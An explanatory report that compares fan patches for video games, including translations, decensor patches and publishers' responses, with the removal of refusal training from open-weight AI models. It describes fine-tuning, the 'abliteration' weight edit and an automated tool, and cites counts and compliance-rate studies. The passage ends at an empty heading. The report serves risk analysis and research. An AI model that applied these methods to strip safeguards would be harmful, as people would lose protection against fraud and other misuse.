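# Fan patches for games and the removal of safety behaviour from open-weight AI models

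## How games and AI models are altered after release

A fan patch is an unofficial file that changes a released video game when a player applies it to their own copy. Fans were translating Japanese games into English by 1993, when a Dutch group did so for the MSX home computer. The practice spread in the late 1990s along with emulators, programs that let a PC run console games. Many fan patches are fan translations, which put a game into a language its publisher did not offer or replace a poor official translation. Others restore content that a publisher cut. Copyright holders could object to much of this and mostly have not, but their tolerance is not a licence and they can withdraw it.

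Since 2023 a similar community has grown up around open-weight AI models. Anyone with the hardware can download, run and alter these models because their weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, are public. Developers usually train the models to refuse requests they consider harmful. Other people then publish altered versions that seldom or never refuse. This report calls these versions safety-stripped models, though their makers prefer "uncensored" or "abliterated". Game fans also talk of removing censorship, so people may think the two practices deserve the same tolerance. Whether they do depends partly on what each kind of alteration involves.

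### Why official releases differ from the originals

Localisation is the official adaptation of a game for another market, including its language, images and sensitive content. Some publishers translate only the box and the manual. Others translate the on-screen text but keep the original voices, and the most thorough re-record every line of speech, which is expensive. The team that localised *Fable II* into five languages had 270 actors and 130 other staff. Publishers weigh these costs against expected foreign sales and often decide against a release, which is why so many fan translations exist.

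Adapting a game can also mean cutting content. Age-rating boards, such as PEGI in much of Europe and CERO in Japan, judge each game by its content, and a publisher that wants a younger audience may drop a scene to get a lower rating. Console makers have their own content rules for games sold on their machines. National law and related official policy impose further limits. For many years, publishers removed Nazi symbols and much of the blood from German editions, while the Chinese authorities banned one strategy game set in the Second World War because its maps showed Tibet as an independent state.

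Publishers make some changes that no rule requires, based only on a guess about local taste. The heroine of one Japanese horror game is seventeen in the Japanese version and nineteen in the European and American versions. The North American edition of another game omits the original's bikinis. Publishers seldom explain such decisions, so players often cannot tell whether a lawyer, a ratings board or a cautious marketing department prompted a given change.

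A decensor patch is a fan patch that restores what an official release removed or softened, whatever the reason for the change. German players, for instance, have long used "blood patches" to bring back the gore of the international version.

### How a fan patch works

To a computer, a game is a long row of numbers. Some of them encode dialogue, others pictures or sound, and others the instructions that make the game run. A fan patch lists the places where the altered game differs from the original, together with the new values. An invented game of only eight numbers is enough to show the principle:

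| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 14 | 7 | 7 | 31 | 2 | 90 | 5 | 61 |
| Patch | | | | 12 | 44 | | | |
| Patched game | 14 | 7 | 7 | 12 | 44 | 90 | 5 | 61 |

The patch is a single instruction to write 12 and 44 starting at position 4. Someone who has the patch but not the game learns nothing about the other six numbers and has nothing to play. A more realistic game might have 4,000,000 numbers, of which a translation replaces 150,000. The patch then contains less than 4 per cent of the translated game, and the other 3,850,000 numbers must come from the player's own copy.

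Fans generate these lists with a program. They edit a copy of the game until it works as they want, and the program then compares the edited copy with the original. Computer scientists call this data differencing. The program takes a source S (the original game) and a target T (the edited copy) and computes a difference D, so that anyone with S and D can rebuild T. The fans publish D, and the player supplies S.

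A patch therefore works only on one exact edition of a game. Suppose a later printing of the invented game has an extra 9 at the front, which shifts everything else by one place. The same patch would overwrite a 7 and the 31, leave the 2 unchanged, and probably break the game.

A patch is not entirely separate from the game. A translated script derives from the original script even if the two share no data, and some people circulate complete games with the patch already applied, sometimes on reproduction cartridges. But fan translators generally defend distributing the patch alone, arguing that it is useless without the game.

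### Weights, safety training and refusal

An AI model is also a file of numbers, called weights, but they have a different function. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes a model as layers of connected nodes in which each weight sets the strength of one connection. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) compares the weights to the knobs and dials of a machine.

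For example, a node with two inputs might multiply them by the weights 0.5 and −1 and add the results. The inputs 2 and 3 then give 1 − 3 = −2, and the inputs 4 and 1 give 2 − 1 = 1. Changing the second weight to −0.5 changes these answers to −0.5 and 1.5. The file holds only the weights, and the node calculates an answer when it receives inputs. Real models have billions of weights and more complicated arithmetic, but they also calculate their answers from stored weights.

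Developers set a model's weights by training it in stages. During pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The resulting base model has a broad range of information, but pretraining is not meant to teach it which requests to refuse.

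Post-training comes after the base model has been trained and uses far less computing power. Developers train the model further on chosen examples and reward the kinds of output that people prefer. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse requests its developer considers harmful. These refusals come from the same weights that produce the model's grammar and its knowledge of chemistry, not from a separate file.

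A chatbot on a company's website usually has safeguards outside the model as well as those trained into it. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), developers of the most advanced closed systems often combine training with classifiers, which are separate programs that screen content, and with enforcement of their usage policies. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of the trade in safety-stripped models, covers alterations that target refusals trained into the weights, not external filters. The developer's external filters make little difference to someone running a downloaded model at home, because they run on the developer's computers.

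### Open and closed release

Bengio and colleagues set out a scale of openness for AI models. At one end, outsiders cannot use the model at all. Next come models that people can use only through an app, or through an interface that lets their own software send requests, sometimes with the option of paying the developer to adapt the model. All of these count as closed because the developer keeps the weights. A model is open-weight when the developer lets the public download its weights. A few developers also publish the training data and code.

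Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that "open-weight" is a more accurate name for most downloadable models, which are often called "open source", because their releases leave out the datasets and the means of training. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of AI models, produced the framework together. Licences also vary. Meta, for example, attaches conditions to its Llama models.

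People who have kept an old game running will recognise the attractions of open weights. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists several in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*: users can run the model privately, adapt it to their own tasks, and rely on a version that its provider cannot change or retire. Bengio and colleagues add that outside researchers can study such models and communities can adapt them to languages that large companies neglect.

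In exchange, the developer gives up control. It can no longer see what people do with the model, and nobody has to install a corrected version if it publishes one. Tse and colleagues call open release one-directional because a company can open a closed model at any time but cannot reverse the release. AISI points out that monitoring, classifiers and user bans all require control over access. Without that control, the developer has to rely on the safeguards it built into the weights, and anyone who has the weights can train or edit the refusals out of them.

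### Compliance rate and uplift

Researchers can describe how far an alteration has gone by the model's compliance rate, which is the share of harmful test requests it fulfils. A model that fulfils 50 of 200 such requests has a compliance rate of 25 per cent. "Compliance" here means doing what the user asked, not obeying a safety policy, so a high rate is a bad result from the developer's point of view.

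*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a study of altered open-weight models, found that the unmodified models it used for comparison complied with 19.2 per cent of unsafe requests on average. The fair measure of an alteration is therefore how much it raises compliance above the original model's rate.

The figure also depends on how the tester marks the answers. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on terrorist misuse of AI, reports a pilot with nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models. Full refusals made up 57 per cent. Another 15 per cent were what the article calls hedged compliance, in which the model opens with a refusal or a warning and then supplies the content. A tester who looked only at the opening words could have counted 72 per cent as refusals. Compliance rates from studies that use different requests and marking are therefore hard to compare.

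A model can comply with a harmful request without giving a useful answer. Uplift is the help a model gives towards a harmful act beyond what a person could get from ordinary public sources. It is close to zero if a search engine would have found the same material just as quickly, or if the answer is confidently wrong.

Researchers measure uplift directly with an uplift study, which compares people who have a model with people who have only a baseline such as the internet. For example, if 10 out of 50 people succeed at a task with the internet alone, and 15 out of another 50 succeed with a model as well, the success rate rises from 20 to 30 per cent and the estimated uplift is 10 percentage points. A model that complies with every request may still give no uplift if it lacks the relevant information, while a more capable model that usually refuses may give a lot on the few occasions when it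 complies.

Bengio and colleagues use the term marginal risk for the risk a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. The estimate can depend on the baseline. A model stripped of its safety behaviour may look dangerous compared with a search engine but add very little risk compared with a similar model that has been downloadable for a year. Bengio and colleagues also warn that small increases in risk, each acceptable alone, can add up over successive releases.

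### What people publish, and what it changes

A fan patch normally omits the original work, whereas a safety-stripped model usually circulates as a complete working copy. In the notation used above, fans publish D and the makers of safety-stripped models publish T. Redistributors, who repackage and republish models altered by others, then compress T to run on consumer hardware. 10a Labs found this practice to be routine. Some alterations are published as an adapter, a small add-on that works only with the original model, but most users of a safety-stripped model never need the original.

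Leaving the game out of a patch protects the publisher's sales, because the player still has to get the game from somewhere. The developer of an open-weight model has already made the weights available for anyone to download, so a complete altered copy does not necessarily reduce its sales in the same way. The complete copy does affect how many people can use the altered model. Tse and colleagues observe that a single modification can give a large number of users a model with compromised safeguards, and none of them needs the skill to repeat the modification.

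The two kinds of alteration also differ in what they change. A game's dialogue and pictures are fixed content. A decensor patch puts back a scene that the original artists drew, or something close to it, and a critic can look at the scene and decide whether it was worth cutting. Removing a model's refusals changes how it answers requests, including requests that neither the developer nor the person who altered it thought of. Bengio and colleagues call settings of this kind open-ended domains, in which developers typically cannot anticipate and test every way that people might use a system. Someone may remove a model's refusals because it kept declining to write violent fiction, but the next person to download that copy can ask it about something else.

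Changes to a model's weights are also harder to limit to their intended effect. The invented patch rewrote two numbers and left six unchanged. In a model, changing one number shifts the answer to almost every input, as in the example of the node with two inputs. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that stripped models can perform measurably worse than the originals and behave quite differently from them, and Tse and colleagues cite research in which further training on harmless data accidentally weakened a model's safeguards. A fan patch that changes a game's program code can also have unforeseen effects, such as a crash in the final level, but these ordinarily stay inside the game.

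## How game publishers have responded to fan patches

Publishers have responded to fan patches in four main ways. Many have kept silent, some have bought a fan translation and published it themselves, and some have ordered the fans to stop. Others have imitated the decensor patch by selling a cut game in one shop and giving away the missing content elsewhere. One company can respond in several of these ways. Nintendo left perhaps the most famous fan translation alone, but according to Axios' *Fan-made games can't escape Nintendo* (2022), it has sent hundreds of takedown notices to other fan projects. Anyone using fan patches as a precedent therefore has to look at individual cases and what the publisher stood to lose in each.

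### Silence

Nintendo released *Mother 3*, a role-playing game, in Japan in April 2006. It was the sequel to *EarthBound*, which had a devoted following in America, and fans there had sent the company a petition with 31,000 signatures in support of the series. Nintendo did not answer. Clyde Mandelin, the professional translator who led the fan translation, told Stewart (2013), in *Best of ND 2013*, that the people behind the fan website Starmen.net refused to start translating until they were sure there would be no official version. When an inside source told them that Nintendo would consider one, they prepared a presentation in favour of it. They decided to translate the game themselves only after this effort failed.

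About a dozen people then translated some 1,000 pages of dialogue. They also had to rewrite the game's text display code, because it gave every character the same width, which suits Japanese but not English. The team estimated that a freelance translation would have cost $30,000. They published the patch on 17 October 2008, and players downloaded it more than 100,000 times in the first week. Mandelin had expected a few tens of thousands of downloads in total.

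Nintendo knew about the project. The president of its American branch said in February 2007 that he had heard of it, and Mandelin told Stewart that when some of his friends visited the company, staff there brought up the translation and said they couldn't wait for it. The team's policy was to stop if Nintendo asked. The closest thing to a request was an email shortly before the release, signed "Anonymous Localization Producer", that appealed to them not to publish. They traced it to Japan. Mandelin thought it probably did come from a Nintendo employee, but it was too vague to settle the matter, and the team went ahead after discussing it for a night. He said a clear message from the company would have stopped him.

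*Mother 3* is the best example of tolerance in the strict sense. Nintendo knew what the fans were doing and could have ended it with one letter, but it neither stopped them nor approved of the patch. Mandelin has offered the company his translation for free, but Nintendo released the game on Switch only in Japan, in 2024.

The *Mother 3* team translated a game that had no English version. A decensor patch reverses a publisher's decision, so one might expect publishers to mind it more than a translation. Nintendo's strategy game *Fire Emblem Fates* came out in Japan in mid-2015 and in the United States in February 2016. For the American edition, Nintendo removed a scene that some players considered homophobic and cut most of a mini-game in which the player pets the other characters. It also replaced a long conversation between two assassins with a joke in which neither of them speaks.

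Kotaku Australia reported that fans had started to alter the Japanese version within 24 hours of its release and hoped to finish an English translation before Nintendo did. One of the two team leaders disliked Nintendo's localisations, while the other had no concerns about censorship. They also planned a separate patch for the American edition that would restore the missing scene and the mini-game. The team disbanded after about nine months, and more than a dozen new volunteers took over. Kotaku Australia later wrote that the game's roughly 1,100 optional conversations had exhausted the original members, who said that Nintendo had never sent them a cease-and-desist letter. The restored American edition was still only a plan at that point, so the case is weaker evidence of how Nintendo responds to decensor patches than fans sometimes assume.

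*Tokyo Mirage Sessions #FE*, a Nintendo game about pop idols, is better evidence because its decensor patch was released, soon after the game came out in the West in June 2016. Nintendo Life (2016) reported that the patch put characters back into bikinis and restored their original ages and the cutscenes. Its makers also used the original voice recordings to rebuild the second chapter, which in Japan had dealt with gravure modelling, a genre of swimsuit photography. The game's co-director, Mitsuru Hirata, had some sympathy with the complaint and told fans in a second Nintendo Life article that he had at first been disappointed that Western players would not get the same experience as Japanese players.

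Nintendo's re-release of the game for the Switch in January 2020 used the cut Western version everywhere, including Japan, where the game had previously been uncut. Nintendo Life (2019) reported that the company apologised to Japanese customers for advertising the new edition with pictures from the old one, and offered refunds. The article mentions the fan patch but no action against it. This is only weak evidence that Nintendo never acted, though the article would probably have mentioned a public takedown.

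### Adoption

Publishers adopt fan patches more rarely, but these cases are much easier to document because the publisher has a reason to talk about them. The best-known case is *Ys: The Oath in Felghana*, an action game by the Japanese developer Falcom. Jeff Nussbaum, an American fan of the series, translated the script for a patch to the PC version and finished the first draft in seven days.

In 2010 the American publisher XSEED was preparing an official English edition for the PSP, Sony's handheld console. Its localisation specialist Tom Lipschultz told McCarroll (2010), in *Ys*, that it seemed "almost silly" to make a new translation when a good one already existed. XSEED bought the script from Nussbaum and used the time this saved for editing. In one scene a warrior interrupts a praying priest. In the fan version he says that it is too soon to give up, and XSEED's editors gave him a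 more dramatic line about not bothering God yet. Lipschultz himself translated the material new to the PSP edition, a prologue and an adventure diary.

Nussbaum likewise told the fan website Digital Emelas that XSEED approached him because the script was finished, had a good reputation among fans and would save a lot of time. The company later used his translations of two more *Ys* releases, and he remembers seeing his name in the credits as one of the best moments of the work. He did not like every change, and thought one edit to a villain's last line weakened the scene.

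XSEED bought translated text rather than a patch. A fan translation is new work that an official publisher would otherwise have to pay for, so the two sides have something to trade. Mandelin collected further examples in *Fan Translations that Became Official Translations* on his website, Legends of Localization. JAST USA, which publishes Japanese games in English, based its edition of *Aselia the Eternal* on a fan group's translation and made similar arrangements for *School Days HQ* and *Steins;Gate*. In another of his examples, the Japanese company Minori sent cease-and-desist emails in 2010 to a group that was translating its game *ef*, and the two sides then agreed on an official release that used the group's translation.

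One such deal collapsed after a Spanish group persuaded a publisher to consider its translation of *Fragile Dreams* but did not keep up its side of the work. Mandelin was listing successes and warned that he might have some details wrong, so his list cannot show how often publishers agreed. It also includes only translations. A decensor patch offers the publisher nothing comparable, because the publisher already owns the missing scene and chose to leave it out.

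### Imitation

Some publishers, however, started making their own decensor patches. The practice developed around Valve's Steam, the dominant online shop for PC games. A publisher submits a version of the game to Steam without the sexual or otherwise sensitive scenes, then offers those scenes as a separate download on its own website. Players who want the scenes can add them to the copy they bought on Steam.

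MangaGamer, which sells Japanese visual novels (illustrated on-screen stories) in English, said in July 2017 that it was preparing more of its games in this form, with free patches and the same price on Steam as in its own shop. A few months later, Valve told developers they could no longer post links to such patches on Steam, according to Anime News Network's *Developers* (2017). Sekai Project also received Valve's message. JAST USA had earlier adopted the group's unofficial translation for *School Days HQ*, and by 2017 Sekai Project was itself a publisher, with developers who pointed customers to decensor patches.

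The practice continued after Valve's rule about links ended. In January 2022 the publisher Ghostlight released the role-playing game *Mary Skelter 2* on PC without a mildly erotic mini-game that the Nintendo Switch edition had kept. After players complained, Ghostlight released the mini-game as a free patch that they had to copy into the game's folder by hand. Werner, in *Mary Skelter 2 Publisher Caves in and Removes Censorship in PC Edition*, noted that neither Steam nor its competitor GOG carried the patch and inferred that the shops' conditions had caused the cut. He added that publishers of far more explicit games often used the same method. More recently, *Evenicle 2 Finally Comes To Steam As Evenicle* (Lopez, 2026) reported that *Evenicle 2* had reached Steam in November 2026 in a non-adult version with an optional patch for over-18s.

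Shops disagree about what must be cut from a game. The visual novel *Perennial Dusk -Kinsenka-* went on sale on Steam with part of its story missing, and a separate patch supplied the rest. Automaton's *Japanese visual novel releases on Steam with part of story removed* pointed out that the Japanese shop DLsite sold the complete game as suitable for all ages. Customers outside Japan could not buy that version, so the patch was their only way to read the whole story in English. Shops do not always set the rules themselves. 404 Media reported that when Steam banned "certain kinds of adult content" in July 2025, Steam blamed restrictions from payment processors and financial institutions.

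Official patches of this kind partly support the fans. The publisher cut the scenes to satisfy a shop, and since it gives them to anyone who asks, it evidently does not think they are too harmful for its customers to see. But the publisher owns the scenes, decides whether to restore them and is responsible for the result, so its choice to restore them does not give outsiders permission to do the same.

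### Suppression

Square Enix's response to a fan translation of *Final Fantasy Type-0* shows how quickly a publisher's attitude can change. The company released the game for the PSP in Japan in 2011. It also prepared an English version with recorded voices but shelved it by 2012 without telling the public, according to Kotaku's *Final Fantasy Fan Translation Has Become A Fiasco*. In mid-2012 a fan in Spain who used the name SkyBladeCloud announced an unofficial translation. For almost two years Square Enix neither objected nor said whether it would release the game in English.

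In March 2014 the fans announced that they would publish their patch on 8 August. Square Enix then contacted them. Its representative warned that the company would protect its copyrights, but proposed seeking a solution that suited both sides and asked SkyBladeCloud to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Kotaku understood that the talks were friendly and that the company saw legal action as a last resort. Other members of the team guessed that an official English version was coming and discussed whether, if so, to hold back the patch to avoid hurting the official version's sales.

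SkyBladeCloud released the patch on 8 June, two months early and against the wishes of colleagues who wanted to correct it further. He estimated that players downloaded it 100,000 times in four days. On 10 June Square Enix announced an English edition for the Xbox One and PlayStation 4. Over the following weeks it sent legal requests, and SkyBladeCloud took down the patch and almost everything he had written about it. He denied having known that the announcement was coming and thought Square Enix had improvised it in response to the patch. The company declined to comment. The dispute ended without a court case, so it produced no ruling on game modification.

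The official edition did not replace the patch for everyone, because it ran on newer and more expensive machines. Techdirt's *Square Enix Nixes 3 Years Of Fan Translation Work On PSP* (2014) complained that many PSP owners would be left with no English version they could play. It also sharply criticised SkyBladeCloud's conduct. Square Enix had acted against fan projects before, sending cease-and-desist letters to the makers of two unofficial *Chrono Trigger* projects, a remake and a new story that connected the game to its sequel. MTLR's *Video Games and Intellectual Property*, a law journal article, considers Square Enix's arguments in those cases very strong.

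Capcom went further in 2017, when it had a fan translation taken down even though it had no English edition to protect. Two fans had translated one of its *Ace Attorney* courtroom games and published the result as videos of someone playing it. Techdirt's *Capcom Manually DMCAs English Translation Of Ace Attorney Game* reported that a person at the company, not an automatic filter, had found the videos. It said there was no apparent reason for the decision, since Capcom had announced no release outside Japan. One of the translators told Kotaku that they had not expected trouble. Unlike a patch, though, the videos let people follow the whole story without the game, so they could have reduced sales of the English edition that Capcom published in 2021.

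### Hot Coffee and the cost of restored content

In all of these cases, a patch could at worst annoy the publisher or cost it some sales. The "Hot Coffee" affair of 2005 was far more expensive. Rockstar Games had built a sex scene into *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*, then disabled it but left it on the disc. A Dutch programmer, Patrick Wildenborg, published a small modification for the PC version that switched the scene on, and players found ways to reach it on consoles too. Rockstar at first blamed hackers, who had only found the scene.

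The American ratings board investigated, and in July 2005 it changed the rating of *San Andreas* from Mature (17 and over) to Adults Only (18 and over). The big American retail chains did not stock Adults Only games, so they took it off their shelves. Rockstar had to produce a new edition without the scene, its parent company Take-Two cut its sales forecast, and Australia withdrew the game's classification, which made it illegal to sell there.

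Even players who never installed the Hot Coffee modification could no longer buy the game in an ordinary shop. The damage to Rockstar came from the ratings board and retailers, who held it responsible for what was on its disc. A patch that brings its own material is less of a threat to the publisher. The *Tokyo Mirage Sessions* fans, for example, used files from the Japanese edition, so nobody could accuse Nintendo of hiding those files in the Western one. The lesson of Hot Coffee for publishers was to delete unwanted scenes instead of locking them, which makes the scenes harder to restore.

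### What fans believe publishers owe them

Fans who restore content argue that the publisher has let them down, and rarely argue from copyright. Craig Norris, a media scholar at the University of Tasmania, examined this complaint in a study of *Yakuza 3*, a Sega game about Japanese organised crime. Sega released the game in Japan in 2009 and cut the hostess clubs and some smaller attractions from the Western version, which came out in March 2010. A Sega representative told fans that the alternative had been no Western release and described the missing material as "a little less trivia".

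In *Expectations denied*, Norris analysed a discussion on Sega's forum in which players listed everything the company had cut from the game. By April 2012 the discussion had 151 posts and over 14,000 views. The cuts mattered to the players because the parts of the game depended on one another. In the Japanese version, for instance, players collected gifts to win over the hostesses. The gifts were still in the Western version but no longer had a purpose, and some of the hostesses now appeared in a hamburger restaurant. One player missed leafing through the magazines in a convenience store, and felt that this small loss broke the illusion of being in Japan.

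Norris explains the anger with the idea of a moral economy, which he takes from the media scholars Joshua Green and Henry Jenkins, who took it from the historian E. P. Thompson. People who trade with one another share expectations about what is fair, so they may feel cheated even by a legal deal. The *Yakuza* players had bought the earlier games and recommended them to friends, and in return they expected Sega to respect what they valued about the series. Norris calls this a kind of non-legal ownership, a moral or cultural custodianship over the game.

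Several players concluded that fans should restore the content if Sega would not. One suggested a patch for the Japanese version, and another offered to work for Sega for free. No patch appeared, because the PlayStation 3 was too difficult to modify. Sega gave in anyway and released *Yakuza 4* in the West with minimal cuts. The series' producer, Masayoshi Kikuchi, said the demand for complete content had surprised him.

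Not everyone on the forum felt wronged. One player estimated that Sega had removed about ten hours from an enormous game and told the others to be thankful they had it at all. Before the release, the head of Sega Australia had complained that the fans who demand Japanese games most loudly are often reluctant to buy them. We can't judge how widespread the sense of betrayal was from a single discussion thread, which the angriest customers had most reason to join. But Norris does establish that these fans justified themselves by blaming Sega for spoiling something they had paid for and cared about.

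### What tolerance depended on

Publishers almost never explain why they leave a patch alone, so their reasons have to be inferred by comparing cases. One reason may be that the patch doesn't threaten sales. Nintendo had no English edition of *Mother 3* on sale for the patch to compete with. The *Tokyo Mirage Sessions* patch worked on the Western edition, so anyone who used it without pirating the game had bought that edition first. The quarrel over *Fire Emblem Fates* didn't appear to hurt Nintendo either, since Kotaku Australia found that the game was outselling its predecessor. However, no one measured how any of these patches affected sales, and a patch can lead people to pirate a game as well as import it.

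Publishers seem more likely to suppress a fan patch when they plan an official release, because they then have more to lose. *Mother 3* and *Type-0* were both Japanese role-playing games that fans translated after the publisher failed to, and each patch reached about 100,000 downloads within days. Nintendo had no plans for an English release of *Mother 3* and did nothing, while Square Enix was about to announce one for *Type-0* and had the patch removed. But a planned release doesn't always lead to suppression. The *Fates* team was openly trying to beat an official translation and, by its own account, never heard from Nintendo. Its patch was unfinished and needed the Japanese edition, which may have made it too small a threat for Nintendo to act.

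Fans also improve their chances of being left alone by not taking money. Don McGowan, formerly the chief lawyer of The Pokémon Company, told Plunkett in *Pokémon's Former Chief Lawyer On Shutting Down Fan Games & Honeymoon Business Deals* that when he learned of a fan project, he waited to see whether it raised funds, for instance on Kickstarter, before sending a takedown notice. He was talking about fan projects in general, not about translations. Nintendo's behaviour partly fits this pattern. When it had 379 fan games removed from the website Game Jolt, it mentioned the advertising revenue that the pages earned. But in December 2016 it also stopped *Pokémon Prism*, a free modification of an old *Pokémon* game, four days before its release.

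Fans who make patches defend them largely by stressing that players should own the original game. The *Mother 3* team opposed piracy and urged players to import the game or, once it was out of print, to buy official merchandise. But Vice observes that players who patch an old console game have probably downloaded their copy from a website. Publishers know this, so they probably tolerated fan patches because a patch is not a complete game, rather than because they believed every user had paid. Many of the projects that Nintendo has shut down, such as a remake of *Metroid II* and the fan game *Pokémon Uranium*, could be played without owning any Nintendo product.

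Goodwill also matters. "No one likes suing fans," McGowan told Plunkett, and a company that does so can expect the kind of bad press Square Enix got. The *Mother 3* team gave the publisher reasons to be generous by waiting for an official version, promising to stop on request and offering its work for free. SkyBladeCloud, by contrast, published early, during negotiations and over his own team's objections. Conduct alone does not explain why one patch survived and the other did not, because Square Enix also had a product to sell. Still, a publisher can more easily wait when it trusts the fans to stop if asked.

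### The projects that left no record

This evidence covers only cases that became public, so it misses most projects that publishers stopped privately. In a hypothetical set of 100 fan patches, publishers might ignore 60, publicly force the removal of 10 after release, and stop the other 30 with private letters that the makers never mention. The public record would then include 70 patches, of which publishers had suppressed 10, or 14 per cent, while the true figure would be 40 per cent.

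These numbers are invented, but *Type-0* shows how such a gap could arise. SkyBladeCloud's non-disclosure agreement prevented him even from confirming that he had talked to Square Enix. If he had agreed to hold back the patch, as some of his colleagues were willing to do, outsiders would have thought that another fan translation team had run out of energy. The *Fates* team's collapse looked like that too, and we have only its members' word that Nintendo was not involved.

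Many obscure patches may have survived only because no lawyer had heard of them. McGowan mostly learned of fan projects from news articles or links sent by colleagues, and he warns his law students that press coverage is the worst thing that can happen to one. A patch that the publisher never knew about can't be counted as tolerated. Nintendo's silence over *Mother 3* is valuable evidence because we know the company was aware of the patch, but we don't know this about most fan patches.

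## Who removes safety behaviour from models, and on what scale

People who remove refusals from AI models are easier to count than people who patch games, because most of them publish on the same website, Hugging Face. The site hosts more than two million AI models, and anyone with an account can upload an altered one and label it "uncensored". Researchers have used these labels to estimate how many such models exist, who publishes them and how quickly the number is growing. The estimates depend heavily on what the researchers searched for, and they cover the people who make these models much better than those who use them.

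### From hobby to paid service

By 2023, hobbyists were taking models that companies had released, training them further until they seldom refused requests, and publishing the results. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found that publication of these modified models first accelerated in mid-2023, around the release of Meta's Llama 2, and again that autumn, after the French company Mistral released a model. The study's author thinks the pattern reflects established groups adapting each new release. Game fans can start just as quickly, as they did with *Fire Emblem Fates*, but they take far longer to finish a patch.

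A second method came out of academic research. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, traces it to a 2024 paper reporting that refusals in open-weight chat models depend on a single pattern in the models' internal calculations. Editing the weights to suppress that pattern removed the refusals, apparently with little damage to the model's other abilities. Hobbyists called the edit "abliteration" and began to publish the altered models. At that stage they still needed a working knowledge of a model's internals.

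In November 2025 people began using a free program that automates the edit. 10a Labs found no models made with it in October and 132 in November, more than half of that month's output. The program's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, was a German programmer living in India who objected to a few large companies deciding what AI may say. By May 2026, according to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, said the work had once required a senior data scientist but now needed only a laptop costing about $400.

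Businesses have since joined the hobbyists. At the end of August 2026, a start-up in Palo Alto launched a large model with its safety behaviour removed and advertised it for work that other models refuse. The free models remain easy to find. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models with labels of this kind in July and still had many of them in November.

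Weidmann died in late November 2026, according to *German AI Researcher Found Dead In Locked Room At Bhopal Home* (Free Press Journal, 2026). In his last public post, on 28 November, he urged people to shape AI for themselves because it might become the lens through which they see the world. His program is open source, so others can continue to maintain it.

### How many models and how many makers

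The most detailed count is the survey that 10a Labs published in September 2026. Its researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and collected everything published by 15 producers they already knew to be prolific. They found 17,727 repositories, the pages where people publish a model's files. They then used OpenAI's language model GPT-5 to sort the repositories, and it rejected 30 per cent as irrelevant. Of the remaining 12,360, it classified 3,471 as original altered models and 8,164 as compressed copies. The rest were mostly blends of several models, and some were datasets.

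The originals date from January 2024 to early March 2026 and came from at least 1,055 producers. Of these, 61 per cent published only one model, while 22 accounts produced 31 per cent of the originals. One of the leading producers altered models from 72 families in 79 days.

Output rose sharply once people could automate the work. Producers published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before the program appeared, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months afterwards. The number of producers grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. About 49 per cent of people who used the program stopped after one model, compared with 69 to 75 per cent of those who relied on further training.

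10a Labs attributes this surge to the program. The program was probably the main cause, but 10a Labs' own figures suggest that it was not the only one. In early 2026 it accounted for 54 per cent of new originals. If the same share held for the whole period since November, people were still producing about 155 models a month by other or unidentified methods, well above the earlier total of 89. Either the older methods were spreading too, or many makers used the program without mentioning it. The second is plausible because 21 per cent of the originals in the survey carried no information about method.

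In the survey, Chinese models were the starting point for only 1 per cent of new repositories in the first quarter of 2024. By the second quarter of 2025 their share had reached 55 per cent, and it has since stayed at around half. Alibaba's Qwen models account for most of this. 10a Labs attributes the change to Qwen's wide availability and found little sign that makers chose models because they were Chinese. Makers also favour small models. About 41 per cent of the entries have between 3 and 8 billion weights, a size that runs on an ordinary graphics card or a laptop.

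### How far the alterations work

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* appeared in the journal *Future Internet* in October 2025, just before the automated program came into use. Its author searched Hugging Face for similar terms and found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts by 9 September 2025. This total is more than twice the 10a Labs figure, but it includes compressed copies as well as originals. Over half of the repositories hold files in a format designed for consumer hardware. With compressed copies included, the 10a Labs collection contains about 12,000 models.

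The earlier study also recorded 43.1 million downloads in total, with no data for 837 repositories. By comparison, a single unmodified Qwen model, popular with people who run AI at home, had 38.4 million downloads at the time. Safety-stripped repositories averaged about 5,500 downloads each. Many people alter models, but five well-known accounts supplied 61 per cent of the downloads and twenty accounts supplied 86 per cent.

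A label does not prove that an alteration worked, so the author tested 20 of the altered models and five unmodified ones. He gave each model 50 requests on subjects such as fraud, disinformation and discrimination, nearly all of them worded plainly, without tricks to get round a refusal. On average, the altered models complied with 80.0 per cent of the requests, compared with 19.2 per cent for the unmodified models.

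The study shows a large difference between the altered and unmodified models, but it does not give the precise effect of altering any one model, or an average for all 8,608 repositories. Partial answers counted as compliance. GPT-5 marked the responses, and in a sample of 300 its verdicts on whether a model had complied matched the author's 99.7 per cent of the time, so the marking is probably sound. The choice of models is a bigger concern. One of the five unmodified models complied with 39 per cent of the requests, while the other four averaged about 14 per cent. The author also chose the altered models by a rule that favoured large, recent ones from each family, and only some of them had their own original in the test.

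The effect varied with the kind of request. For harmful instructions, such as writing a message to trick people out of their passwords, compliance rose from almost zero to more than 75 per cent. Compliance rose least for requests that invited prejudice, possibly because makers had not concentrated on those refusals. Model size made no consistent difference, and some models with 14 billion weights complied as often as others with 70 billion. On average, the altered models still failed to comply with a fifth of the requests, despite being advertised as "uncensored".

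### What the counts miss

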